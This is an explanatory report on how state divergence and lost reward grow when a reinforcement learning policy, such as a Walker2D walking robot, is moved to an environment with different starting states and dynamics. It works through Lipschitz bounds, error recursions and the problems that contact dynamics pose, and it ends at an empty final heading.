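# How errors grow when a reinforcement learning policy is tested in an environment with different starting states and dynamics

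## What does it mean for training and test environments to differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to act. The program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more total reward. Engineers often train a policy in one environment and use it in another. In robotics, they usually train it in a simulator, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damage, and then use it on a physical machine whose friction, weight and motors never quite match the simulator. The mismatch at any instant may be tiny, but each action starts from where the previous one left the robot, so small differences can build on one another and take the robot far from the path it followed in training. Depending on the conditions, the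 differences grow exponentially, grow slowly or die out.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of test zero-shot because the policy gets no further training in the new environment. The survey notes that when a policy moves from simulation to reality, the dynamics, the sensor readings and the distribution of states generally change, while the reward probably does not. The theory of error growth mostly treats a narrower case, in which only the starting states and the dynamics differ. Both environments have the same states, actions and reward, and the policy observes the state exactly.

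### A walking robot as a decision process

A standard test case is the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forward, backward, up and down. It has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, connected by six motorized hinges.

The *state* is a list of eighteen numbers that describes the robot at one instant: its horizontal position, the height and tilt of its torso, the angles of its six joints, and the velocity of each of these. The policy normally receives only seventeen of them, because the horizontal position doesn't affect how the robot should walk. An *action* is a set of six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. The *policy*, written π, takes the state and returns an action, and is usually a neural network. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state. Here, a physics engine computes the state 0.008 seconds later. The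 *starting-state distribution* describes how episodes begin. Walker2D starts upright with its torso at a height of 1.25 meters, and the simulator adds a random number between −0.005 and 0.005 to every position and velocity.

At each step the robot receives 1 point for staying up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 meters or tilts by more than one radian.

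States, actions, dynamics, reward and starting distribution together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, and perhaps on chance, but on nothing earlier. The number of steps is the *horizon*, T. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

R = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ), summed from t = 0 to T.

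Here sₜ is the state at step t, r is the reward and γ is the *discount*, a number no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts for 37 percent of its full value, and one at step 500 for less than 1 percent. The discount also shrinks the reward lost to errors that arise late in an episode.

### Too few episodes, or the wrong environment

A policy can do worse in the test than in training for two quite different reasons, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, separate them. Suppose that training used n episodes. The gap between the average return over those episodes and the expected return in the test environment is at most the sum of two terms:

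|average over n training episodes − expected return in the training environment|

\+ |expected return in the training environment − expected return in the test environment|.

The first term is the *intrinsic error*. It arises even if the two environments are identical, because the training episodes are a finite sample, which may have been lucky. For a policy fixed in advance, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. If all returns lie within a range of width c, then by Wang and colleagues' formula the average over 100 episodes is within 0.14c of the true expectation with 95 percent probability, and the average over 10,000 episodes is within 0.014c. But the learning algorithm chose the trained policy because it did well on those episodes, so Wang and colleagues need a bound that holds for every candidate policy at once. That bound is looser, but it also falls as n grows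 if the environment is smooth and the policies have a limited number of parameters.

The second term is the *external error*, which more training episodes don't reduce. Even a million episodes on a slippery simulated floor provide no information about how the policy will perform on a rough one. The rest of this report is about the external error.

It helps to distinguish the cause of the external error from its size. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call the difference between a simulated and a real environment the "reality gap", and the resulting difference in a policy's return the "performance gap". They point out that a large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap if the policy is robust. A small performance gap doesn't show that a policy is good, either. Kirk and colleagues observe that a policy that acts at random will probably do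 equally badly in both environments and so have a gap of zero.

### Running both environments on the same noise

Measuring how far the test trajectory drifts from the training trajectory requires choosing which two trajectories to compare. Even in the same environment, two Walker2D episodes start in slightly different states, because the simulator draws new random numbers each time. Each of the eighteen coordinates varies by up to 0.005 either way, so two starting states can be as much as 0.042 apart. Comparing one random training episode with one random test episode would mix this variation with the effect of the changed environment.

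Wang and colleagues remove the difficulty by taking the randomness out of the environment and drawing it beforehand. They draw a list of random numbers ξ₀, ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on before the episode begins, and then write

s₀ = I(ξ₀) and sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, π(sₜ), ξₜ).

The initialization function I turns the first random draw into a starting state. The transition function T turns the current state, the action and the next draw into the next state. (T also denotes the horizon, but the function always has arguments in parentheses.) Once the draws are fixed, nothing else is random. The test environment has its own functions, I′ and T′, and we can run it on the same list of draws. Any distance between the two trajectories then comes from the differences between the environments. Statisticians call this way of rewriting a random process the reparameterization trick.

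Pairing the episodes does not change the external error, because the expected return in each environment depends only on that environment's own probabilities, not on whether the two share random numbers. The gap between the two expected returns is at most the average gap between the paired returns, so a bound on the drift for each list of draws gives a bound on the lost return.

Ng and Jordan (2013) used this device earlier in *PEGASUS*, where they fixed the random numbers in advance to compare many policies fairly within one environment. In their example, an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. They draw a number ξ uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose the first state when ξ is at most 1/3. They note that such a mapping from ξ to the next state exists for any transition probabilities, and that there are usually many to choose from.

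The choice matters for comparing environments. Suppose that the next state is simply a random number between 0 and 1. One can generate it as ξ in the training environment and as 1 − ξ in the test environment. The probabilities are then identical, yet the paired states can differ by as much as 1. The trick is only useful if one writes both environments in matching form. Even then, sudden jumps cause trouble. If the test environment raises the 1/3 in Ng and Jordan's example to 0.34, a few values of ξ now lead to a different state altogether, and the largest paired difference is the full distance between the two states, however small the change in probability. (Distances between whole probability distributions, such as total variation and Wasserstein distance, treat such cases differently.)

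### Two numbers for the mismatch

With shared noise, two numbers suffice to describe how much the environments differ. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, who extend the analysis to policies that work from camera images, state both in a single assumption:

‖I′(ξ) − I(ξ)‖ ≤ ε for every ξ,

‖T′(s, a, ξ) − T(s, a, ξ)‖ ≤ ζ for every s, a and ξ.

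The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The *initial mismatch* ε is the largest distance between the two starting states under the same draw. The *one-step mismatch* ζ is the largest distance between the next states when both environments begin from the same state, with the same action and the same noise. (The main theorem of Wang and colleagues uses the letters in this way too, but one of their lemmas writes ζ for the initial mismatch.)

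If a technician sets the robot down tilted forward by 0.02 radians, a little over one degree, and everything else is the same as in training, then ε is 0.02 and ζ is zero. The only disturbance is at the start, and the physics afterward are unchanged from training.

A change in friction between versions of Walker2D is an example of ζ. In versions 2 to 4, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 set both to 1.9, so the right foot slides less and takes more force to move. A policy that learned to walk in version 4 meets different dynamics in version 5 when the right foot slides, but not while that foot is in the air. To show roughly how large the difference is, a block sliding on level ground would be about 0.08 meters per second slower under the higher friction value after one 0.008-second step. Unlike the tilt, this disturbance recurs every time the foot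 slides.

*Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) describes two backflip policies tested on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The first learned the flip on a simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid body, and it succeeded there but failed on the real robot. The model left out the increase in resistance to rotation when a real robot extends its legs, so the robot turned too little and landed on its back. The second policy, transferred to a full-body simulation before deployment, completed the flip. Its training had varied the initial pose as well as friction, trunk inertia and motor strength, so it covered differences in both starting states and dynamics.

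The two numbers, ζ and ε, don't cover everything that can go wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes four gaps between simulation and reality. ζ corresponds to the dynamics gap, which covers errors in mass, friction, motors and delays. ε corresponds to part of the distribution gap, which includes initial states that training missed. Neither number accounts for misleading sensors or a badly chosen measure of success.

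Both definitions use the worst case. ζ has to cover every state, including ones the robot never enters, whereas Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as an average over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. A simulator that is excellent in mid-stride but poor at the instant of a hard landing has a small average gap and a large ζ. Both definitions also depend on the choice of units, because the distance adds up meters, radians and velocities. Measuring height in centimeters instead of meters may change both numbers even though the physical systems are the same.

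### How strongly a function can stretch a difference

Whether a small mismatch stays small depends on how sensitive the dynamics and the policy are to their inputs. The usual measure of sensitivity is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. The function f(x) = 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the inputs 2.0 and 2.1, which are 0.1 apart, produce the outputs 6.0 and 6.3, which are 0.3 apart. The function f(x) = x/2 has a constant of 0.5, so it halves the distance between inputs.

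Wang and colleagues assume that four such constants are finite. L_t1 limits how much the next state changes when only the current state changes, and L_t2 limits how much it changes when only the action changes. L_π1 limits how much the policy's action changes with the state, and L_r limits how much the reward changes with the state. The first three combine into the growth factor, which limits how much one full step can increase the difference between two states.

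This assumption is questionable for walking robots. The floor exerts a force on a robot's foot only when the two touch. Many simulators model this as an abrupt switch, and *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) describes the resulting discontinuity, in which the contact force jumps as the foot's position changes. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay a fixed distance apart, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Softer contact models avoid the jump by letting the foot press slightly into the ground, but a realistically stiff floor still makes the constant very large. The bounds then hold but may be too loose to be useful.

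### Why a policy is not like a classifier

Test data that differ from training data are an old problem in machine learning. An image classifier trained on daylight photographs will make more mistakes on photographs taken at dusk. But a mistake on one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. If the classifier gets one photograph in a thousand wrong, it will average 0.1 mistakes per hundred, and the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of photographs.

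A policy's actions help determine its later inputs. If the walker pushes off slightly too hard, it lands in a slightly different posture, and the policy must respond to that posture next. The dynamics and the policy together form a *closed loop*, a single map from each state to the next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, study a related setting in which a policy learns to copy an expert. A policy that errs with probability p in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²p mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may carry it into states for which the expert gave no example. If p is one in a thousand and T is 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. In their setting the error begins in the policy rather than the environment, but it spreads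 in the same way.

Errors are worst when the robot reaches states that training didn't cover. Simulated environments, such as Walker2D, commonly end an episode as soon as the robot falls, so the policy is never trained on what happens next. In *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026), a study of legged robots on obstacle courses, training episodes ended when the robot's body touched the ground or an obstacle. After a real fall, the robot was in a state not encountered in training, and the policy's actions became unpredictable.

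But the loop can also help the robot, because a policy that reads the state at every step may be able to correct a deviation. Walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with varied dynamics and learned models of the motors, now routinely work on real robots without further training, according to *Physical AI*. So knowing that the mismatch per step is small isn't enough to predict how far a trajectory will drift. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares two ways of training a simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D from data. The first trains the simulator to predict a single step, and the second trains it on runs of its own predictions. The first simulator's error was 10 percent smaller after one step, but five times as large as the second's after 368 steps, a little over seven seconds.

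## How does a small difference grow from one step to the next?

The growth of errors follows from a single inequality. Let dₜ be the *state divergence* at step t, the distance between the training trajectory and the test trajectory when both use the same policy and the same random draws. Then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ν·dₜ + ζ.

Each step multiplies the existing divergence by at most the growth factor ν, and the difference between the environments adds at most the one-step mismatch ζ. The proof relies on little more than the triangle inequality, the fact that going straight from A to C is never longer than going through B.

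### One step of the proof

Suppose that at step t the training robot is in state sₜ and the test robot is in state s′ₜ, a distance dₜ away. Imagine a third robot that starts in the test robot's state but obeys the training dynamics for one step. It lands in T(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ), ξₜ). Using this as the intermediate point, the triangle inequality gives

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖T′(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ), ξₜ) − T(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ), ξₜ)‖

\+ ‖T(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ), ξₜ) − T(sₜ, π(sₜ), ξₜ)‖.

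The first distance is between the test robot and the imaginary one. Both start from the same state with the same action and noise and differ only in their dynamics, so by the definition of ζ their next states are at most ζ apart.

The second distance separates the imaginary robot from the training robot. These two obey the same dynamics but start dₜ apart. Since the policy reads the state, their actions may differ too. The difference in state alone can move the outcome by at most L_t1·dₜ. The actions differ by at most L_π1·dₜ, which can move the outcome by a further L_t2·L_π1·dₜ. (Strictly, this is a second use of the triangle inequality, with T(sₜ, π(s′ₜ), ξₜ) as the intermediate point.) Adding everything up,

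dₜ₊₁ ≤ (L_t1 + L_t2·L_π1)·dₜ + ζ.

The factor in parentheses, ν, is the dynamics' sensitivity to the state plus the product of their sensitivity to the action and the policy's sensitivity to the state. This sum adds the policy's response even when the response corrects the error, so ν can be much larger than the true growth.

For example, if L_t1 = 0.97, L_t2 = 0.1 and L_π1 = 0.8, then ν = 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.05. If the two robots are 0.01 apart, the difference in their states contributes at most 0.0097 to their distance after the next step, and the difference in their actions contributes at most 0.0008. A one-step mismatch of 0.001 brings the maximum distance to 0.0115.

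### From one step to many

At the start the divergence is at most the initial mismatch ε. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

d₁ ≤ νε + ζ,

d₂ ≤ ν²ε + νζ + ζ,

d₃ ≤ ν³ε + ν²ζ + νζ + ζ,

and, after t steps,

dₜ ≤ νᵗε + ζ(1 + ν + ν² + … + νᵗ⁻¹).

The sum in parentheses is a geometric series. It equals t if ν is exactly 1, and otherwise (νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1), so that

dₜ ≤ νᵗε + ζ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1).

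Two lemmas by Lyu and colleagues are special cases of this formula. Their Lemma 4 covers an environment in which only the starting states have changed, so ζ = 0 and the formula reduces to νᵗε. Their Lemma 5 covers one in which only the dynamics have changed, so ε = 0 and the formula reduces to ζ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1), which they write in the equivalent form ζ(1 − νᵗ)/(1 − ν).

Their ν has one more ingredient, because their policies work from camera images. An *encoder*, a network that condenses each image into a list of features, sits between the image and the policy. If the encoder can stretch differences by a factor L_φ, then the policy's part of the growth factor stretches with it:

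ν = L_t1 + L_t2·L_π1·L_φ.

With the numbers above and an encoder that doubles differences, ν rises from 1.05 to 1.13. Over 100 steps, this raises νᵗ from about 130 to about 200,000. Both lemmas assume that the images are free of distractions, such as a new background. The paper handles such distractions with a separate term.

### Growth factors below, equal to and above 1

The long-run behavior of the bound on the divergence depends on whether the growth factor is below or above 1. The table shows this bound for ε = 0.01 and ζ = 0.001.

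| Step | ν = 0.95 | ν = 1 | ν = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.11 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 519 |

When ν is below 1, the bound levels off at ζ/(1 − ν), here 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. At that distance, the closed loop removes 5 percent of the divergence per step, or 0.001, the same amount the mismatch adds. The starting error has no lasting effect. By step 100 it contributes only 0.00006 to the bound, and a robot that started 0.5 away from its training counterpart would end up within the same 0.02. The divergence may never reach zero, because the environments differ at every step.

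When ν equals 1, existing error carries over unchanged from one step to the next. The error starts at 0.01 and each step adds 0.001, so the bound rises in a straight line to 0.11 at step 100.

When ν is above 1, each step enlarges the error carried over from earlier steps. At ν = 1.05, the starting error grows to 1.3 by step 100 and the accumulated mismatch to 2.6. For Walker2D, 100 steps take only 0.8 seconds. The bound of 519 at step 200 is too large to tell us how far off course the robot will be, since a robot can only bend and move so much.

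Exponential growth can also be too slow to matter. With ν = 1.001, νᵗ reaches only 2.7 by the end of a 1,000-step episode, and the bound on the divergence is then about 1.7, compared with 1.01 at ν = 1. The value of ν depends on the length of the simulator's time step. A factor of 1.05 per 0.008-second step compounds to a factor of about 445 per second. If the steps were half as long, the same growth would be a factor of about 1.025 per step.

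### Why a more accurate simulator buys so little time

In the unrolled sum, a mismatch from k steps ago contributes νᵏζ to the present bound. At ν = 1.05 and step 100, the mismatch from the first step has grown from 0.001 to 0.125, while the one from the latest step is still 0.001. The first fifty steps supply 92 percent of the total from ζ. At ν = 0.95, 93 percent comes from the last fifty steps instead, and at ν = 1 every step contributes equally. So a simulator that is inaccurate only at launch adds most to the later bound when ν is above 1, and hardly anything when ν is well below 1.

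If an engineer improves the simulator and the starting procedure enough to halve both ζ and ε, the bound is half as large at every step. At ν = 0.95, the level at which it settles drops from 0.02 to 0.01. At ν = 1, the bound takes 210 steps instead of 100 to reach 0.11. But at ν = 1.05, the bound doubles about every 14 steps, so halving it only delays its growth by about 14 steps. It passes 1 at step 87 instead of step 73, which is 0.11 seconds later for Walker2D. Halving ζ alone delays the crossing by 8 steps, and halving ε alone delays it by 4.

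Halving both mismatches delays the crossing by about ln 2/ln ν steps, however accurate the simulator already is. Making both a thousand times smaller would move the crossing from step 73 to step 214, a delay of a little over a second. Lowering the growth factor ν is much more effective. Reducing it from 1.05 to 1.02, with the mismatches unchanged, lowers the bound at step 100 from 3.9 to 0.38. To get the same reduction by improving the simulator, both mismatches would have to be ten times smaller.

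### Could a better proof give a smaller bound?

The same assumptions cannot give a tighter bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) derives the same geometric sum for a program that predicts many steps ahead with a learned model of its environment, and gives an example in which the error equals the bound exactly. In that example, the state is a single number. The true dynamics multiply the state by K, and the learned model multiplies it by K and adds a constant Δ.

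With K = 1.05, Δ = 0.001 and starting states 0.01 apart, every inequality in the proof becomes an equality, and the trajectories are 3.9 apart after 100 steps. A smaller bound requires more information about the system than its Lipschitz constants and the size of the mismatch.

Asadi and colleagues work with probability distributions instead of paired trajectories. They measure the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. They also fix the sequence of actions in advance, so their growth factor contains no policy term. The recursion is otherwise the same, and it has become the standard account of errors in learned models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the error after H steps as roughly εLᴴ/(L − 1), where ε is the model's one-step error and L is the growth factor.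 This only drops the −1 from νᵗ − 1, so at a growth factor of 1.05 and 100 steps it gives 2,630 times the one-step error instead of 2,610. The textbook gives this growth as a reason why many methods run their learned models for only a few steps at a time.

### A mismatch limit for every state and action

The proof uses the one-step mismatch only at the states the test robot visits. If ζ is 0.001 along the whole test trajectory, large simulator errors at other states don't affect the result. But nobody knows beforehand which states the robot will visit, so Lyu and colleagues assume a limit on the mismatch that holds for every state, action and random draw.

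The proof also works if the imaginary robot starts in the training robot's state and follows the test dynamics, which is in effect what Wang and colleagues do in their lemma on changed dynamics. The mismatch then matters only along the training trajectory, which engineers can record. However, L_t1 and L_t2 must now describe the test environment, which may be a physical machine whose sensitivity is hard to measure. Asadi and colleagues point out that either version is valid, so one can use whichever environment has the smaller growth factor, as long as the limit on the mismatch holds along the other environment's trajectory.

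Measuring a limit on the mismatch that covers every state is laborious. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, did it for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, by comparing a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes noise. The model has only three state variables, two for position and one for heading. From each point on a fine grid of states, they ran both systems for one step of 0.01 seconds with each of 441 control inputs, averaging 1,000 noisy runs of the simulator each time. They used Lipschitz constants to limit how much worse the mismatch could be between grid points.

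At the grid points, a limit of about 0.01 on each position coordinate was enough. Extending the limit to all states raised it to about 0.11, even though the modeled robot can move at most 0.01 in one step. This limit also applies only to the average next state, whereas ζ has to cover every random draw of the next state. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours, and a similar grid for Walker2D, with only ten values for each of its eighteen coordinates, would have a billion billion points.

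Sangeerth and colleagues let the limit vary with the state and the control input instead of using one constant. In the recursion, the local mismatch then replaces ζ at each step. Even an approximate map of the mismatch can help with design. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), a controller that ignored the mismatch drove a simulated wheeled robot into an obstacle, while one designed to account for it reached the target. In the TurtleBot study, a controller based on an earlier map that left out the simulator's noise collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the controller based on the new map had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

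### Is the policy smooth?

The proof also needs L_π1 to be finite. It is finite for an ordinary neural network, because each layer can stretch differences only by a limited factor. Lyu and colleagues checked this condition on a simulated walker. They recorded ten trajectories of a trained policy, drew 10,000 pairs of states from them, and plotted the difference in action against the difference in the encoder's features. All the points lay below a straight line through the origin, so they concluded that the policy satisfies the condition.

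That is weaker evidence than it seems, because any finite set of points with distinct features lies below some line. The steepest slope in a sample is only a lower limit on the constant, and the bound requires an upper limit.

Measured slopes may be too low to guarantee a limit on the error. Multiplying the factors of all the layers gives a guaranteed figure, but it is often enormous and may be too high to be useful. Wang and colleagues calculated a product of this kind as a rough measure of L_π1 for policies trained on an artificial task, and it ranged from about 33,000 to 2.2 million. With L_π1 = 33,000 and L_t2 = 0.1, ν would be above 3,300, and a starting error of 0.01 could grow to 33 in a single step. The true constants may be far smaller.

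### Why contact breaks the assumption

The dynamics are a harder problem than the policy because the force jumps when a foot meets the ground. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, use a falling block to illustrate two separate effects.

The first is the sudden change in speed when the block lands flat and its velocity drops to zero almost at once. Suppose two feet come down at 1 meter per second, one a millimeter lower than the other. The lower foot touches the ground a thousandth of a second earlier. For that thousandth of a second, it is at rest while the other is still moving at full speed, so a difference of 0.001 meters in position has become a difference of 1 meter per second in velocity. If both feet then stay at rest, the velocity difference disappears when the second one lands, but the Lipschitz constant still has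 to be large enough to cover the brief spike.

The second effect lasts. If the block lands on one corner, it tips toward whichever side its center of mass is on, even if the offset is slight, so two nearly identical landings can leave it lying in quite different positions. The same can happen to a robot whose foot lands on the edge of a step.

When an object sinks into a surface, a soft contact model pushes it back out like a spring. Parmar and colleagues dropped a 10-centimeter cube in MuJoCo, the physics engine that Walker2D uses. The cube sank 12 millimeters into the floor at a stiffness close to MuJoCo's default, and 40 millimeters at a stiffness 25 times lower. Real objects often deform too little to see.

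The floor's stiffness also determines the Lipschitz constant. At the near-default setting, one extra millimeter of penetration adds 2.5 meters per second squared to the upward acceleration. Over one time step of 0.00674 seconds, this changes the velocity by about 0.017 meters per second, so a difference of 0.001 in position becomes a difference in velocity about 17 times as large. At the softest setting, the factor is about 0.7. With a floor as stiff as a real one, it would be far larger than 17.

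A soft simulator meets the proof's requirement that one of the two environments be smooth, but ζ then cannot be made small if real contact is abrupt. Take two almost identical states, one in which the real foot just touches the ground and stops, and one in which it just misses and keeps moving at 1 meter per second. A smooth simulator gives nearly the same next velocity for both, so it must be wrong by about 0.5 meters per second or more in at least one of them. Tuning the simulator cannot bring ζ below that.

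*ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) found that learned models which assume continuous motion make unrealistic predictions about impacts and about *stiction*, the friction that keeps two touching surfaces from sliding until the push is strong enough. Its method learns smooth quantities, such as the distance between two bodies, and derives the abrupt forces from them. With 60 seconds of real data, it predicted realistic impacts. A model like this can reduce the mismatch, but the dynamics it describes still change abruptly, and ν is no smaller.

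### Allowing for a jump

Lyu and colleagues propose a repair. They allow the next states to differ by an extra constant B, on top of the amount that smooth dynamics would permit:

‖T(s, a, ξ) − T(s′, a, ξ)‖ ≤ L_t1‖s − s′‖ + B.

Including B in the proof changes the recursion to dₜ₊₁ ≤ ν·dₜ + ζ + B. The jump then counts as extra mismatch at every step, even when no foot touches the ground. If B is 0.5 and ν is 1, the bound grows by more than 50 in 100 steps. The bound stays above zero even when the training and test environments are identical and the true divergence is zero. With B added, the theorem is valid but still uninformative about a robot whose feet strike the floor.

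Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory fails if no such constant exists. They consider abrupt changes uncommon in most real and simulated systems outside emergencies, such as a robot dog falling. That is reasonable for a drone in open air or an arm moving through free space, but much less so for walking or handling objects, which routinely involve making and breaking contact.

### Environments with separate states

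Smoothness also fails when the states are separate items, such as the squares of a board. Two different squares are at least one square apart, so one state can't be only slightly different from another. As in Ng and Jordan's example, even a tiny change in the probabilities makes ζ at least one square. Wang and colleagues call such transitions "inherently non-smooth" and say that their main theorem doesn't apply to these transitions.

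One can replace the choice of a single square with a smooth blend of all the squares, which Wang and colleagues describe as an approximation. But the closer the blend is to a single square, the more sharply it responds to small changes in the probabilities.

Averaging over the random draws works better. If the 1/3 in Ng and Jordan's example rises to 0.34 and the two states are neighboring squares, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0067 squares, because only that much probability has to move one square. This keeps the measured mismatch small, but the bound can still grow quickly from step to step. Asadi and colleagues calculate a Lipschitz constant of 2 for a small grid with obstacles, because two neighboring squares can end up two apart after the same move, for instance when an obstacle blocks the move from only one of them. Doubling at every step turns a distance of one square into a bound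 of 1,024 squares after ten steps, even though the grid is only a few squares wide.

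## Which costs more reward, a wrong starting state or wrong dynamics?

Wrong dynamics almost always reduce reward more than an equally large mismatch in the starting state, because they disturb the robot at every step rather than once. The size of the difference depends on the growth factor ν and the discount γ.

### From distance to lost return

To turn state divergence into lost reward, Wang and colleagues assume that the reward is Lipschitz too, so that two states a distance d apart differ in reward by at most L_r·d. For the forward-speed part of Walker2D's reward, L_r is 1, because a robot that is 0.1 meters per second slower earns 0.1 less per step. If R and R′ are the training and test returns under the same random draws, then

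|R′ − R| ≤ L_r Σ γᵗdₜ,

and inserting the bound on dₜ gives

|R′ − R| ≤ L_r·ε Σ γᵗνᵗ + L_r·ζ Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1).

All sums run from t = 0 to T. The first term is the reward lost to the wrong starting state, and the second is the reward lost to the wrong dynamics.

The assumption about the reward fails when an episode can end early. In Walker2D, a robot with its torso just above the 0.8-meter limit is in nearly the same state as one with its torso just below it, but only the first keeps earning reward. The bound therefore applies better to a robot that gradually slows down than to one that falls over.

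Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues combines these two terms with the intrinsic error, the part of the gap that comes from having only n training episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for every candidate policy at once, the average training return differs from the expected test return by at most

Rad + L_r·ζ Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) + L_r·ε Σ γᵗνᵗ + O(c√(log(1/δ)/n)).

The last term accounts for chance in which training episodes were drawn. Here c is the width of the range of possible returns, and the O hides a constant factor. Rad is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely the returns of the best-matching policy in the class can follow random plus or minus signs attached to the training episodes. If some policy can follow these random signs closely, a policy can also look good in training by chance.

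The growth factor affects Rad as well. For policies with m parameters, Wang and colleagues show that Rad is at most of the order of β√(m/n), where

β = L_r·L_t2·L_π2 Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1)

and L_π2 limits how much the action changes with the parameters. The sum is the same as in the dynamics term, since a small change in the parameters alters the action at every step, much as different dynamics alter the next state at every step. Keeping this bound on Rad constant when β doubles takes four times as many training episodes.

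### When the bound stays finite

By step t, a starting error can grow by a factor of νᵗ, while discounting multiplies the reward by γᵗ, so the error's contribution to the bound is proportional to (γν)ᵗ. Over an infinite horizon, these factors sum to 1/(1 − γν) if γν is below 1, and to infinity otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the sum is finite only if ν is below about 1.0101. Walker2D takes 125 steps per second, so differences can grow up to about 3.5-fold per second before the bound becomes infinite.

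The dynamics term has the same threshold. Below it, the sum in that term comes to γ/((1 − γ)(1 − γν)). With L_r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the mismatches from the previous section (ε = 0.01 and ζ = 0.001), the limits on lost return are:

| ν | From the starting state | From the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 1.005 | 2.0 | 19.6 |
| 1.0101 or more | none | none |

The loss is finite even when the bound is infinite. If each reward lies between 0 and 5, the discounted return lies between 0 and 500, so no change of environment can reduce it by more than 500. At ν = 1.05, the starting-state term alone exceeds 500 once the episode is longer than about 195 steps, or 1.6 seconds of walking, so the bound gives no information about the loss in longer episodes.

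### The two mismatches at equal size

In the proof, a one-step mismatch in the dynamics acts like a new starting error at every step after the start. An error that enters at step k can do the same damage as one present from the beginning, but k steps later, so the damage is discounted by γᵏ. Over an unlimited horizon, if the two mismatches are the same size, the dynamics term is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) times the starting-state term. At γ = 0.99 this ratio is 99, so the starting mismatch has to be 99 times as large as the one-step mismatch for the two terms to be equal. The ratio is the same for any value of ν, as long as the sums are finite.

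When γν is 1 or more, most of the possible loss falls near the end of the episode. By then, an error that entered k steps late has had k fewer steps to grow, so it is smaller by a factor of νᵏ. For long episodes, the ratio instead tends to 1/ν + 1/ν² + 1/ν³ + … = 1/(ν − 1).

The next table uses no discount (γ = 1) and a horizon of 128 steps, as Wang and colleagues did in their simulation. Both mismatches and L_r equal 1.

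| ν | Starting-state term | Dynamics term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 254 | 127 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2,180 | 109 |
| 1 | 129 | 8,256 | 64 |
| 1.05 | 10,800 | 213,500 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10⁶¹ | 0.9 × 10⁶¹ | 0.5 |

When ν is 2 or more, the starting-state bound is larger than the dynamics bound, contrary to Wang and colleagues' remark that the dynamics bound is larger whenever ν exceeds 1. If errors at least double at every step, the starting error remains larger than all the later ones combined, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never reaches 1. For ν between 1 and 2, the remark holds only if the episode is long enough. Without a discount, 3 steps are enough at ν = 1.05, 6 at ν = 1.9 and 10 at ν = 1.99.

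For most tasks, then, the correction matters only when ν is at least 2. If ν were that large at every step, the bound would be useless anyway, but ν can be that large briefly. In the earlier example of contact with a fairly stiff simulated floor, it was about 17.

The remark also omits the case ν < 1, where dynamics matter most relative to the starting state. There the starting error fades and the total reward lost to it levels off, while the divergence caused by the dynamics persists and reduces reward for as long as the episode lasts. A walker with a good corrective policy may recover within a second from starting at a tilt, yet walk a little slower than in training for as long as it is on a rougher floor.

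Whether the starting mismatch and the dynamics mismatch per step are equal in size depends on the time step. If the simulator took steps of 0.004 seconds instead of 0.008, the dynamics mismatch per step would be roughly half as large, but the starting mismatch would not change.

### What the simulation measured

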